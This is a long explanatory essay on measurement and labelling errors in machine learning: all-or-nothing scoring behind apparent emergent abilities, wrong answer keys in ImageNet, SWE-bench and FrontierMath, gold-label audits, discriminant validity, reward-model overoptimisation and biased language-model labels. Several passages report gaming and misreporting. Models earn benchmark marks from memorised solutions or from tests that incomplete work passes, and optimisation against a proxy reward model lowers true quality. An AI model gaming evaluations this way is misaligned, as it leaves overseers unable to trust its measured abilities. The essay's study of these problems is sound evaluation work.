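| 10 million | 0.8 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 100 million | 0.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 1.8% |
| 1 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 10 billion | 0.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 100 billion | 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |

Of the two smallest models, the second gets more than twice as many digits right as the first, but it would need about 3,000 questions to get one whole answer right. On a test of 100 questions, both would almost certainly score zero, so an observer would miss this improvement and say the ability appeared somewhere above 100 million parameters.

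A threshold can produce an even sharper jump. Suppose three networks of increasing size give every photograph of a person in a hat a score of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55 respectively. With a threshold of 0.5, their recall on hats is 0%, 0% and 100%. Multiple-choice tests behave similarly, because a model gets no credit until it gives the right option the highest probability.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation on GPT-3 models of four sizes. They kept the models' answers to multiplication and addition problems but scored them by how many symbols had to change to make each one right. The jumps became steady improvement. When they went back to all-or-nothing scoring with many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also made jumps appear in image networks by choosing a suitable cut-off.

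In a survey of published claims, more than 92% of the emergent abilities listed for one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. That percentage would also be high if most of the tests used those rules, so the rescored answers are better evidence.

Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on six of their tasks was improving at model sizes where the usual scores were flat, but they objected that this doesn't explain why the usual scores jump when they do. Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that every jump is an illusion. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, concludes that smoother scoring removes some of the jumps produced by all-or-nothing scoring but leaves others. Averaging across training runs can also hide real jumps. For example, runs that differ only in their random seed can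 fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without. If the share of successful runs rises from 10% to 50% to 90% as models grow, the average looks smooth even though each run either succeeds or fails.

If the result holds, the retrieval problem requires a minimum number of layers, which is another threshold that smoother scoring would not remove. Models on either side of it still differ only in degree with respect to depth, because adding layers moves a model past the threshold.

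An all-or-nothing score is sometimes the right one. A payment will not reach the intended recipient if even one of the ten digits in the account number is wrong. A bank should therefore care about the last column of the table, but it could use the column of wrong digits to forecast improvement. Multiple-choice scores are harder to forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found that a forecaster has to predict how much probability a larger model will give to each wrong option as well as to the right one. A model can become more confident in the right answer and still be marked wrong because its confidence in one wrong answer has grown faster.

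## What a test score means when the answer key is wrong

A test score measures how often a model's answers match an answer key. People make mistakes when they write keys, just as they do when they label training data, so a model can lose marks on a multiple-choice test because the option marked as correct is wrong.

The firm can't find out that its target is wrong by testing on photographs it held back from training, because the same annotators answered "no" for every person with their back turned in those too. A network that has learned to look for frontal faces will get a perfect score.

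ImageNet has the same weakness. Its makers showed annotators a picture with one proposed label and asked whether the label fitted. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that they used this procedure for both the training and validation sets. The paper therefore studies 10,000 validation images, ten chosen at random from each category, to learn about systematic faults in the whole dataset. But the shared procedure also makes the validation set a poor check on those faults, because its own labels can contain them.

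### Two models in the wrong order

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the answer key is wrong on 60 of them. Model B answers 98% of the questions correctly, and its accuracy is the same where the key is right as where it is wrong. Model C answers 98% of the correctly keyed questions correctly but repeats all 60 of the key's errors, because it learned from labels with the same pattern of mistakes.

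| | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 940 correctly keyed questions | 921 | 921 |
| Right on the 60 wrongly keyed questions | 59 | 0 |
| Right in total | 980 (98.0%) | 921 (92.1%) |
| Matches the key | 922 (92.2%) | 981 (98.1%) |

Anyone who chooses by score will pick C, which makes about four times as many mistakes as B. An answer that matches a wrong key is wrong, so when two models do equally well on the correctly keyed questions, each extra point for the higher scorer is another wrong answer. C could even do worse than B on the correctly keyed questions and still score higher. If it missed another 58 of them, it would score 923 to B's 922, with a true accuracy of 86.3%.

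A model that never repeats the key's errors can score at most 940. C scored 981, so it must have repeated at least 41 of them. An engineer who knows roughly how many answers in the key are wrong can use this check without knowing which ones.

The reversal happens only if the errors follow a pattern that C could learn, as some of ImageNet's errors apparently did in the comparison by Northcutt and colleagues. If the 60 errors were random, both models would lose about the same number of marks.

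### More questions, same key

With 1,000 questions, the usual 95% range for B's score runs from 90.5% to 93.9%. With 100,000 questions of the same kind, it narrows to 92.0% to 92.4%. B's true accuracy of 98% is outside both ranges. A test of 50 questions would give a range of about 85% to 100%, which includes 98% only because it is so wide.

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng explained the same problem for surveys in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018). He showed that the difference between the average answer in a sample and the average in the whole population is exactly

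ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers, *f* is the share of the population in the sample, and ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person is in the sample. Random sampling keeps ρ very close to zero. If people with one opinion are less willing to respond, ρ does not shrink as more people are asked.

Meng estimated from a large survey about the 2016 US presidential election that ρ was about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump. Even a value this small produces an error of about 2.5 percentage points with 2.3 million responses, or 1% of eligible voters. That error is typical of a random sample of 400 people. The usual formula for the margin of error would give less than a tenth of a point, so a pollster who relied on it would be very confident in a wrong figure.

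The error in Meng's formula comes from who is in the sample, and it disappears when everyone responds, because *f* is then 1. A wrong answer key is worse in this respect, because its error would remain even if the test included every possible question. In the example, unlimited questions with 6% of them keyed incorrectly would estimate B's accuracy about as well as six correctly keyed questions chosen at random.

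### ImageNet relabelled

In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled ImageNet's validation set to find out whether recent progress on the benchmark was real. The original annotators had considered one label at a time, so they accepted "quill" for a feather boa and "passenger car" for a school bus. Beyer and colleagues showed five raters up to eight candidate labels at once and let them accept several. The candidates were the old label and the guesses of six image classifiers.

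The raters saw only 24,889 of the 50,000 images. The researchers kept the old label for the rest because all the classifiers had predicted it. This halved the work but may have left some errors in place, because the predictions of classifiers trained on ImageNet can match a wrong label for the same reason as model C's.

Beyer and colleagues then scored the old labels against the new ones, as if the old labels were a model's answers. The old labels scored 90.0%. Two networks, Noisy Student and BiT-L, scored slightly higher, at about 90.5%, although neither matched the old labels more than 89% of the time.

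Progress also looked smaller on the new labels. Each point gained on the old labels corresponded to 0.86 of a point on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. Noisy Student's 0.8-point lead over BiT-L almost disappeared, though BiT-L may have benefited from having supplied some of the candidate labels. A few pairs of models swapped ranks, but only by fractions of a point.

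Some of the earlier gains probably came from learning the annotators' habits. Pictures labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor and a keyboard, which have ImageNet categories of their own. A model that chose one of the correct labels at random would match the old label about 30% of the time, while Noisy Student matched it 71% of the time. A model might also beat random choice by naming the most prominent object, so this comparison is only suggestive.

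More computing power could even raise a model's score on the old labels while lowering its score on the new ones. When the researchers trained ResNet-152 for three times as long, its score rose from 78.0% to 78.3% on the old labels and fell from 84.1% to 83.8% on the new ones. These differences are small. But longer training improved both scores after the researchers removed the roughly one-tenth of training images whose labels didn't match BiT-L's predictions and changed the loss to allow several labels per image.

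In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) have since relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images from scratch, using seven trained annotators who could consult models' suggestions. They found that about 12% of the old labels were wrong, including the labels on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any ImageNet category. This error rate does not cover the training set.

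The study compared models trained on ImageNet's labels with general-purpose models not designed around those labels. The table leaves out images with no valid category.

| | EVA-02, trained on ImageNet | GPT-5.4, general-purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the old labels | 91.3% | 72.5% |
| Score on the new labels | 91.4% | 77.6% |
| One correct label, and the old label was right | 96.9% | 80.9% |
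| One correct label, and the old label was wrong | 35.6% | 46.1% |

EVA-02 is still well ahead overall after the correction, but it falls behind GPT-5.4 on the images where the old label was wrong. Part of GPT-5.4's advantage on those images may come from the annotation method, since the annotators had seen suggestions from similar models. EVA-02 matched the old labels about 1,370 more times than it gave right answers on correctly labelled images, so it must have repeated at least that many of the 4,150 wrong labels in this comparison, or about a third of them.

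New images don't solve the problem if their labels come from the same method. ImageNet-V2 is a set of 10,000 newer images collected in much the same way as the originals. Volkov and colleagues found that when GPT-5.4 and another strong model gave the same answer, it contradicted the corrected ImageNet labels 4.7% of the time and the ImageNet-V2 labels 11.2% of the time. If the two models are about equally accurate on both sets, most of the difference comes from errors in the ImageNet-V2 labels.

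### Audits of coding and mathematics tests

Tests of language models often use a program as the answer key. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro give a model a description of a problem in real software and run hidden tests on its solution. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics questions, and a program checks the answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, maintains FrontierMath, and OpenAI funded its development.

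Auditors found many faults in all three during 2026. The rates come from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February), OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July), and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June). The rates can't be compared directly because the auditors chose what to examine in different ways.

| Test | What the auditors reviewed closely | Faulty | Share of the whole test |
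|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 problems | 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts | 82 (59.4% of those reviewed) | At least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro, 731 public tasks | 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged | 200 or 249, depending on the reviewers | 27% or 34% |
| FrontierMath, 350 problems | Problems in every tier, in an AI-assisted review followed by human review | 147 | 42% |

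The 59.4% figure for SWE-bench Verified therefore applies only to problems that a strong model had often failed. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems. Because o3 consistently passed the hidden tests for those problems, the tests can't be rejecting every correct solution, but they may be accepting some incorrect ones. An audit of failures mostly finds errors that lower a model's score and can easily miss errors that raise it.

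Many of the faulty tests required details that the problem description didn't mention. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that used any other name would fail. Another came from a software change that fixed three faults, but the description covered only one of them.

GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Like model C, a model with such memories can gain marks from faults in the key. If the 82 faulty problems can't be solved without such memories, a model that lacks them could score at most 83.6%. The best published score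 was 80.9%.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February and withdrew the recommendation in July. Over eight months, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%, and a score of 80.3% means passing about 587 tasks. One count of the faulty tasks left 531 sound ones and a higher count left 482, so the best model must have passed at least 56 faulty tasks by the first count, or 105 by the second. Some of these passes may have been undeserved, because some of the faulty tasks had tests that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers who reviewed the flagged tasks found this fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, more often than any other.

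Epoch AI's estimate of the error rate in FrontierMath rose sharply from its original 7%. Its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) allowed for 10% and concluded that about 20% of the problems in the three easier tiers were probably beyond the models of the time. Models had solved 57% of all the problems in those tiers at least once. The 2026 audit found faults in 43% of the problems in the same tiers, so if no model could match a faulty key, the models had already solved practically every sound problem. That probably overstates their success, since a model may sometimes guess what a badly worded problem was meant to ask. Even so, much of the models' apparent shortfall was due to faults in the test.

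Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model's score rose after the corrections, while the ranking of models stayed similar. The errors had not favoured some models much over others, which is roughly what one would expect if no model had learned them. The wrong key was therefore much more misleading about how hard the problems were for models than about which model was best.

### Why better models need a better key

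Suppose again that 6% of the answers in a yes-or-no key are wrong and that a model's mistakes are unrelated to them. If the model is right 80% of the time, its answers differ from the key on 23.6% of the questions, and the key is wrong in a fifth of those cases. If the model is right 98% of the time, as model B is, the key is wrong in three quarters of them. An engineer who studies B's apparent mistakes to learn how to improve it will therefore be looking mostly at correct answers.

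Real improvements also become harder to see. A model that is right 99.9% of the time makes a twentieth as many mistakes as B, but scores only 1.7 points higher (93.9% against 92.2%). B would gain more than that by repeating the errors in the key. Developers who choose between designs by score may therefore unintentionally favour the one that better predicts the annotators' mistakes.

On a short test, a single grading error can matter. The hardest tier of the original FrontierMath had 48 private problems, so each was worth about two percentage points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that the grading program for one of them had marked five models' correct answers wrong. Such an error mattered less when the best models solved only a few of these problems and nobody was trying to distinguish between models a point or two apart.

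### Better than human

Developers often compare a model's score with a person's. If people wrote the key, the human score measures how often one person agrees with the people who wrote it, and a model can beat that score by agreeing with them more often. A careful person could perform like Model B in the example, which is right 98% of the time but scores 92%. Model C scores 98%, so its developer could advertise it as better than human even though it is less accurate than that person.

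The claim that a model is more accurate than people is easier to defend when the answer key comes from a more reliable source than those people. For example, an examination of the arteries could show that a model had read electrocardiograms more accurately than doctors. The two networks that beat ImageNet's old labels are an intermediate case. They were more accurate than the original labelling procedure, as judged by five raters who could compare several candidate labels. This does not show that they are more accurate than a person who has time to consider the alternatives.

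Volkov and colleagues think that leading general-purpose models now label images at least as well as untrained crowd workers, but they are more cautious about trained annotators. In an earlier case study, their annotators rechecked difficult images on which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had disagreed with them, and accepted its answer about half the time. If the annotators' first answers had been the answer key, the test would have counted all of those disagreements as model errors.

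## Tests that tell the proxy from the intended category

The firm can't discover a wrong target with labels that repeat it, so it needs labels from another source. It should first write down the intended category as a single rule that also settles the awkward cases. For the camera, the rule could be that any living person in the room counts, whichever way they face, but posters and people on screens don't. Someone then slowly applies the rule to a sample of photographs, checking other evidence such as door records, to produce what are called gold labels.

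### A few hundred gold labels

If the firm checks 300 photographs chosen at random, about 30 should be conflict cases, which gives an estimated share of 10%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9/300), or about 3.4 percentage points, and halving it would take four times as many photographs. A larger network that fits the labels perfectly would still misclassify roughly 10% of photographs.

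The firm can find more conflict cases with the same number of checks by looking where they are likely. Imagine that a simple body detector disagrees with the labels on 15% of photographs, and that 60% of those are conflict cases, compared with about 1.2% of the rest. If the firm checks 134 photographs from the flagged group and 166 from the others, it will find about 82 conflict cases instead of 30, and the margin of error will shrink to about 1.9 points. A random check would need about 990 photographs to match that. When the firm calculates the overall share, it has to weight each group by its real size, because the unweighted result, 82 out of 300, would overstate the share at 27%.

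An audit also has to check the group that looks clean. When a check of *n* items finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) audits a language model's labels for remote jobs. Of 35,618 job advertisements, about 28,500 had no "remote" label and no related keyword. Farahat's early readings found no remote jobs among them, but he had read so few that the hidden share could have been as high as 3.3%, enough to move an estimate of about 0.2 by 0.03 to 0.08. After 336 readings without a remote job, the limit fell to 0.9%.

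Gold labels can be wrong too. Farahat used two readers, a person and a language model, who at first agreed on only 67% to 73% of the advertisements. Most of their disagreements were about the category itself, such as whether it includes jobs with some days at home or field jobs with no office, and one written rule settled them. The person also read 200 advertisements twice, first with the salary visible and then with it hidden. The person's remote labels tracked pay about three times as steeply when the salary was visible, although with only 200 advertisements some of the difference may be chance. Whoever makes the firm's gold labels should likewise not see the classifier's answers, which could sway their judgment. Hiding information takes care, because deleting every sentence that mentioned pay, as Farahat first did, also deleted the words about remote work in 6% to 12% of advertisements.

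The test sample should come from the place where the classifier will be used. Liu and colleagues cite an outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals use to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

### Networks of several sizes on the conflict cases

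Once the firm has a collection of conflict cases, it can train networks of several sizes on the same flawed labels and record how often each network gives the training label on those cases and how often it gives the gold label. Larger networks are copying the errors if agreement with the training labels rises with size, and correcting them if agreement with the gold labels rises. With only two categories, one figure is 100% minus the other, but with more, a network can give a third answer, so the firm needs both figures.

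All the networks see the same photographs, so the most informative are the ones two networks label differently. Suppose the larger network switches to the training label on 16 of the 82 conflict cases and away from it on 4. If size made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time.

Even a clear trend can have more than one explanation. A network might output "no" for a person whose back is turned because it learned to reproduce the annotators' labels, or because it can't detect a dark figure at the far end of the room. The firm can test this by retraining the same network on gold labels. If it then detects the figure, the earlier output came from the labels. The firm should also train several networks of each size with different random seeds, since two BERT models of the same size disagreed on about 8% of examples.

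A flat line leaves the question open, because the networks may be too similar in size or the conflict cases too few. Two trends can also cancel out, for example if larger networks get better at rejecting posters but ignore people with their backs turned more consistently. The firm should therefore plot each type of conflict case separately. Only about 16 of its 82 conflict cases would be posters, so it may need to collect more. A trend across three sizes may also not continue at the fourth, as the reversals on PaLM showed.

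### Construct validity and discriminant validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before engineers did, because nobody can observe depression or intelligence directly. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote about *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to. Four years later Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that researchers also have to show that a test does not measure something else. A depression questionnaire has *discriminant validity* if it picks out depression rather than a condition that often accompanies it, such as anxiety.

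Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods, such as depression and anxiety by questionnaire and interview. Depression scores from the questionnaire should correlate more strongly with depression scores from the interview than with anxiety scores from the same questionnaire. If they don't, the questionnaire may mostly measure how people tend to answer such forms.

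This approach needs several measurements of each trait, which the makers of a classifier rarely have. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, offers a statistical test that needs only one measurement of the unwanted trait. The evaluator names one or more outcomes that the classifier may legitimately predict and one that it should not. The test assumes that the classifier predicts the forbidden outcome at least as well as the others, and it drops that assumption only if the data make it implausible. With several legitimate outcomes, it works as follows:

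1. On part of the data, fit a separate curve for each outcome that converts the classifier's score into a probability of that outcome.
2. On the rest of the data, calculate the loss for every person and every outcome.
3. For each person, rank the outcomes from lowest loss to highest, and average the rank of the forbidden outcome over everyone. With three legitimate outcomes, the average expected by chance is 2.5.
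4. Shuffle each person's losses among the outcomes many times, and count how often the shuffled average is at least as high as the real one.
5. If this happens less than 5% of the time, conclude that the classifier predicts the forbidden outcome less well than the legitimate ones. Otherwise, draw no conclusion.

When there is only one legitimate outcome, the evaluator compares the two losses directly. An evaluator who runs several tests needs a stricter threshold, because each additional test is another chance to pass by luck.

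Coston applied this test to a model that uses college grades and admission test scores to predict whether law students will have above-median grades in their first year. The legitimate outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed the test for gender, which was the worst predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of students and the best predicted for only 2.4%. It did not pass for race, which was the best predicted outcome for 91% of students. The dataset records race only as white or non-white. A second model, penalised during training for revealing race, did not pass either.

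The result for race is less clear than it looks, because 93% of the people in the data are white. If a score carried no information about anyone, the curve for race would give every student a 93% chance of being white, and the curve for first-year grades would give every student a 50% chance of being above the median. The loss on race would be 0.07 for each white student, while the loss on grades would be 0.69 for everyone. This useless score would "predict" race better than grades for 93% of students. It could also pass the test for gender. If 57% of students were of one gender and 90% passed the bar, gender would have an average rank of about 2.8, which is above 2.5. Coston fits separate curves to remove the effect of how common each outcome is, but they remove only part of it.

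There is a better reason to worry about the first model. It gives a random white student a higher score than a random non-white student 89% of the time, but it gives a student with above-median first-year grades a higher score than one with below-median grades only 63% of the time. These percentages don't depend on how common each group is. The verdict on the second model is more doubtful, because the correlation between its scores and race was only 0.10, down from 0.39 in the first. A fairer test would compare how far the score reduces each loss below that of a constant guess.

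Coston's other example is COMPAS, a commercial score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The score failed a test that compared re-arrest within two years, the legitimate outcome, with being under 25. But only about a fifth of the defendants in this dataset are under 25, and nearly half were re-arrested, so a useless score would fail too. In the test for race, where the two outcomes are about equally common, COMPAS narrowly missed the threshold of 0.025, with a p-value of 0.0255.

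Coston treats a failed test as inconclusive and advises developers to reconsider the task rather than adjust the model until it passes. A pass also has limits, because a score could predict re-arrest much better than race even if re-arrest is a poor proxy for crime. The COMPAS data also leave out defendants whom the courts kept in jail.

The test suits the firm's camera better, because 48% of its photographs contain a person and 42% show a frontal face. The firm would use gold labels for "person present" as the legitimate outcome and "frontal face" as the forbidden one. A network that fits its labels perfectly would have an average loss of about 0.31 against the person labels and almost zero against the face labels, so the firm could not justify calling it a person detector.

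### Inputs selected for their high scores

A random sample of photographs shows how a classifier behaves on typical inputs. The argument over the most facelike image was about what happens when something searches for high-scoring inputs. Chatbot developers set up this kind of search on purpose. They train a reward model, a network that scores answers, on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly.

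In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effects of optimising against a proxy reward model. Having humans judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

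They did this in two ways. Best-of-*n* generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself. In both cases the researchers measured how far the answers had moved from the original chatbot's by *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution of answers and the old one. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The change in the gold score closely followed these curves:

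- best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The constants α and β differ for each method and proxy. Roughly, α measures how much the first steps of optimisation help, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors cancel the benefit. With both methods, the gold score rises and then falls, and the proxy score keeps rising after the gold score has begun to drop. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers and raises the gold score by 1. Choosing the best of 60,000 would raise it by only 0.66.

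Ordinary random error would not produce such a fall. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the proxy adds independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 0.5, each extra point of proxy score means an average of 0.8 points of extra quality, however high the score. The gold score would keep rising, but more slowly than the proxy score. The fall in the experiments therefore suggests that the proxies' errors were larger or more systematic among the answers that optimisation favoured.

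Larger proxies reached higher gold scores before the decline, and proxies trained on more comparisons also did better. But the labels in this experiment were correct by definition, because the gold model that supplied them also defined what counted as good. The proxies' mistakes were therefore failures to learn correct labels. If the labels had systematically ranked long answers above accurate ones, a larger proxy could have learned that ranking more precisely, and optimisation would have produced longer answers.

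One remedy is to average several reward models, since a mistake by one may not appear in the others. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that this reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the models share some errors. Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi (2025) studied another remedy, which is to collect new judgements on the optimised answers, retrain the reward model and optimise again. Overoptimisation and performance gains both tended to shrink from round to round. The judgements were simulated, so the study doesn't show what happens when human judges keep making the same mistake.

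The firm can run a simple version of this test by taking 100,000 photographs from nights when door records show the building was empty and looking at the hundred with the highest scores. These would probably include the posters, and perhaps a coat on a hook that nobody thought of when writing the labelling rule. The lowest-scoring photographs of occupied rooms would similarly include the turned backs. This search is good for finding types of error, but it can't measure how common they are, because the firm chose the photographs for their scores.

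### A label that is right 92% of the time

Researchers increasingly use language models to label large collections of documents, then use the labels in further calculations. Farahat's study of remote jobs shows how labels that seem accurate can lead to a wrong result. He asked Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, whether each of 35,618 job advertisements was for a fully remote job. He then compared the pay of remote jobs with that of similar non-remote jobs.

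Employers can also mark a job as remote on LinkedIn, the website the advertisements came from. The model's label matched this record for 92% of advertisements, and 88% of the jobs it labelled remote were marked remote; the other 300 or so were false alarms. A researcher who checked only these two percentages would probably have trusted the model, but it missed 2,637 of the 4,787 jobs marked remote.

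The table shows the pay gap that Farahat estimated with different labels. The gap is the difference in the logarithm of pay, so 0.150 means remote jobs pay about 16% more and 0.086 means about 9% more.

| Labels used | Estimated pay gap |
|---|---|
| Employers' record | 0.150 |
| Language model | 0.086 |
| Language model with its false alarms removed | 0.077 |
| Language model with its misses removed | 0.153 |
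| Language model with as many misses, chosen at random | 0.128 |

The misses account for the whole error, and about two thirds of it comes from which jobs the model missed rather than how many. The model tended to catch short advertisements that announce remote work at the top and miss long ones that mention it once. Long advertisements are usually for better-paid jobs, so the remote jobs it missed paid about 8% more than similar ones it caught. Each miss moves a well-paid job from the remote group to the comparison group, and both changes narrow the pay gap between them.

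False alarms do more harm where remote work is rare. Farahat divided the advertisements into ten groups, and in the one where remote work was rarest, the model wrongly flagged only 10 of 3,502 jobs. But it flagged only 26 in total, so 38% of its "remote" jobs were not remote. The true pay gap in this group was 0.417. If the errors had been unrelated to pay, mixing remote and non-remote jobs would have reduced the gap to 0.251. But the misses were related to pay, which lowered it by another 0.139, and the false alarms were for unusually well-paid jobs, which raised it by 0.029. The measured gap was therefore 0.141, about a third of the true one.

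More advertisements would only have made the wrong estimate look more certain. Farahat drew 200 random samples as large as the full dataset, and the usual 95% range around the model-based estimate never included 0.150.

The employers' record was also faulty. When Farahat and the language-model reader checked the advertisements, 86% of the model's apparent false alarms were jobs that the advertisement described as remote but the employer hadn't marked as remote. For about half of the jobs the model appeared to miss, the advertisement didn't include any information about where the work is done, so no model of any size could have identified them from the title and description. But many gave their location only as "United States", and a rule that counts such jobs as remote raised the share found from 45% to 72%. After a correction based on 650 audited advertisements, the estimated gap was about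 0.14, with a 95% range of roughly 0.08 to 0.19, so the uncorrected estimate was nearly 40% too low.

### Correcting for imperfect labels

The firm can use Farahat's correction to estimate how often its rooms are occupied. Its camera gives a positive result for 42% of a million photographs. For each of 300 random photographs, the firm records the gold label and the camera's result as 1 or 0, then subtracts the result from the label. The difference is +1 when the camera misses a person whose back is turned, which happens in 8% of photographs, and −1 when it counts a poster as a person, which happens in 2%. The average difference should therefore be about +0.06, and adding this to the camera's 42% gives a corrected occupancy of about 48%. The margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 5.7 using the 300 gold labels alone.

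This method is a form of prediction-powered inference. It requires no assumption about the pattern of the camera's mistakes, but the gold labels have to be right, and the firm has to know how likely each photograph was to be sampled. Once there are many machine labels, the method's precision depends almost entirely on the number of gold labels. Farahat estimates that measuring the pay gap for remote jobs with a standard error of 0.03 would take about 1,500 audited advertisements, even with the improved label that uses the location rule. Labeling more advertisements with the language model would not reduce that number.

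Researchers can't always collect gold labels alongside the outcome they are studying. The method in *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* (Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron, 2026) requires only the classifier's rates of false alarms and misses, which can come from a small outside sample with no pay data. It simulates many datasets, each with a set of "true" labels and a corrupted copy that has the same error rates as the classifier. The difference between the estimates from the two sets of labels shows how far the errors distort the result, and the method corrects for that distortion. However, it assumes that the label errors are almost unrelated to the part of pay that the other variables don't explain. Farahat's data violate this assumption, because the model missed the better-paid remote jobs.

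In *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, Egami and Shin (2026) estimate how often each labeller is wrong without using any gold labels. They collect at least three imperfect labels for each document, for instance from different language models, and base their estimates on how the labels agree. Their main assumption is that, among documents with the same true label and similar observed features, one labeller's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. They suggest using models from different families and varying the prompts to make this more plausible, and they show how to partly test the assumption when there are more than three labels.

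The method would fail with three networks trained on the firm's photographs. All three would label people with their backs turned as negatives, and they would agree almost perfectly. The calculation would then recover "frontal face" as the true category. A researcher worried about this kind of shared mistake still needs some gold labels.

### Probes

A probe of a network's internal activity can sometimes detect information that the network's answers leave out. The firm could train a probe on gold labels that include plenty of turned backs; a probe trained on the original labels would be a second detector of frontal faces. If the probe correctly identified occupied rooms in new photographs, the present network would already be picking up the necessary information. The firm could then retrain the last layer, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with the bird pictures, instead of buying a larger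 network. A successful probe would not show that the network uses this information for its own answers.

The labels behind safety probes need the same scrutiny. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* uses minimal pairs, which are two texts that differ only in the words that decide the label, to remove shortcuts. One pair in the truth task consists of a true statement that a man served in the United States Army and a false one that he served in the Marine Corps. The pairing stops a probe from relying on the topic or length of the text. With a million labels, the best probes' error on the truth task fell from 0.18 for a model with half a billion parameters to 0.056 for one with 72 billion, where 0.5 is chance.

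But the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, so this trend shows only closer agreement with the labels. In the task on sycophancy, the habit of siding with a user against the truth, the user makes a claim in every conversation and the assistant agrees. The label records whether the claim is false, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting false claims, without detecting whether the assistant was giving in to the user. To distinguish sycophancy from false claims, the researchers would need to add conversations in which the user makes a false claim and the assistant corrects it.
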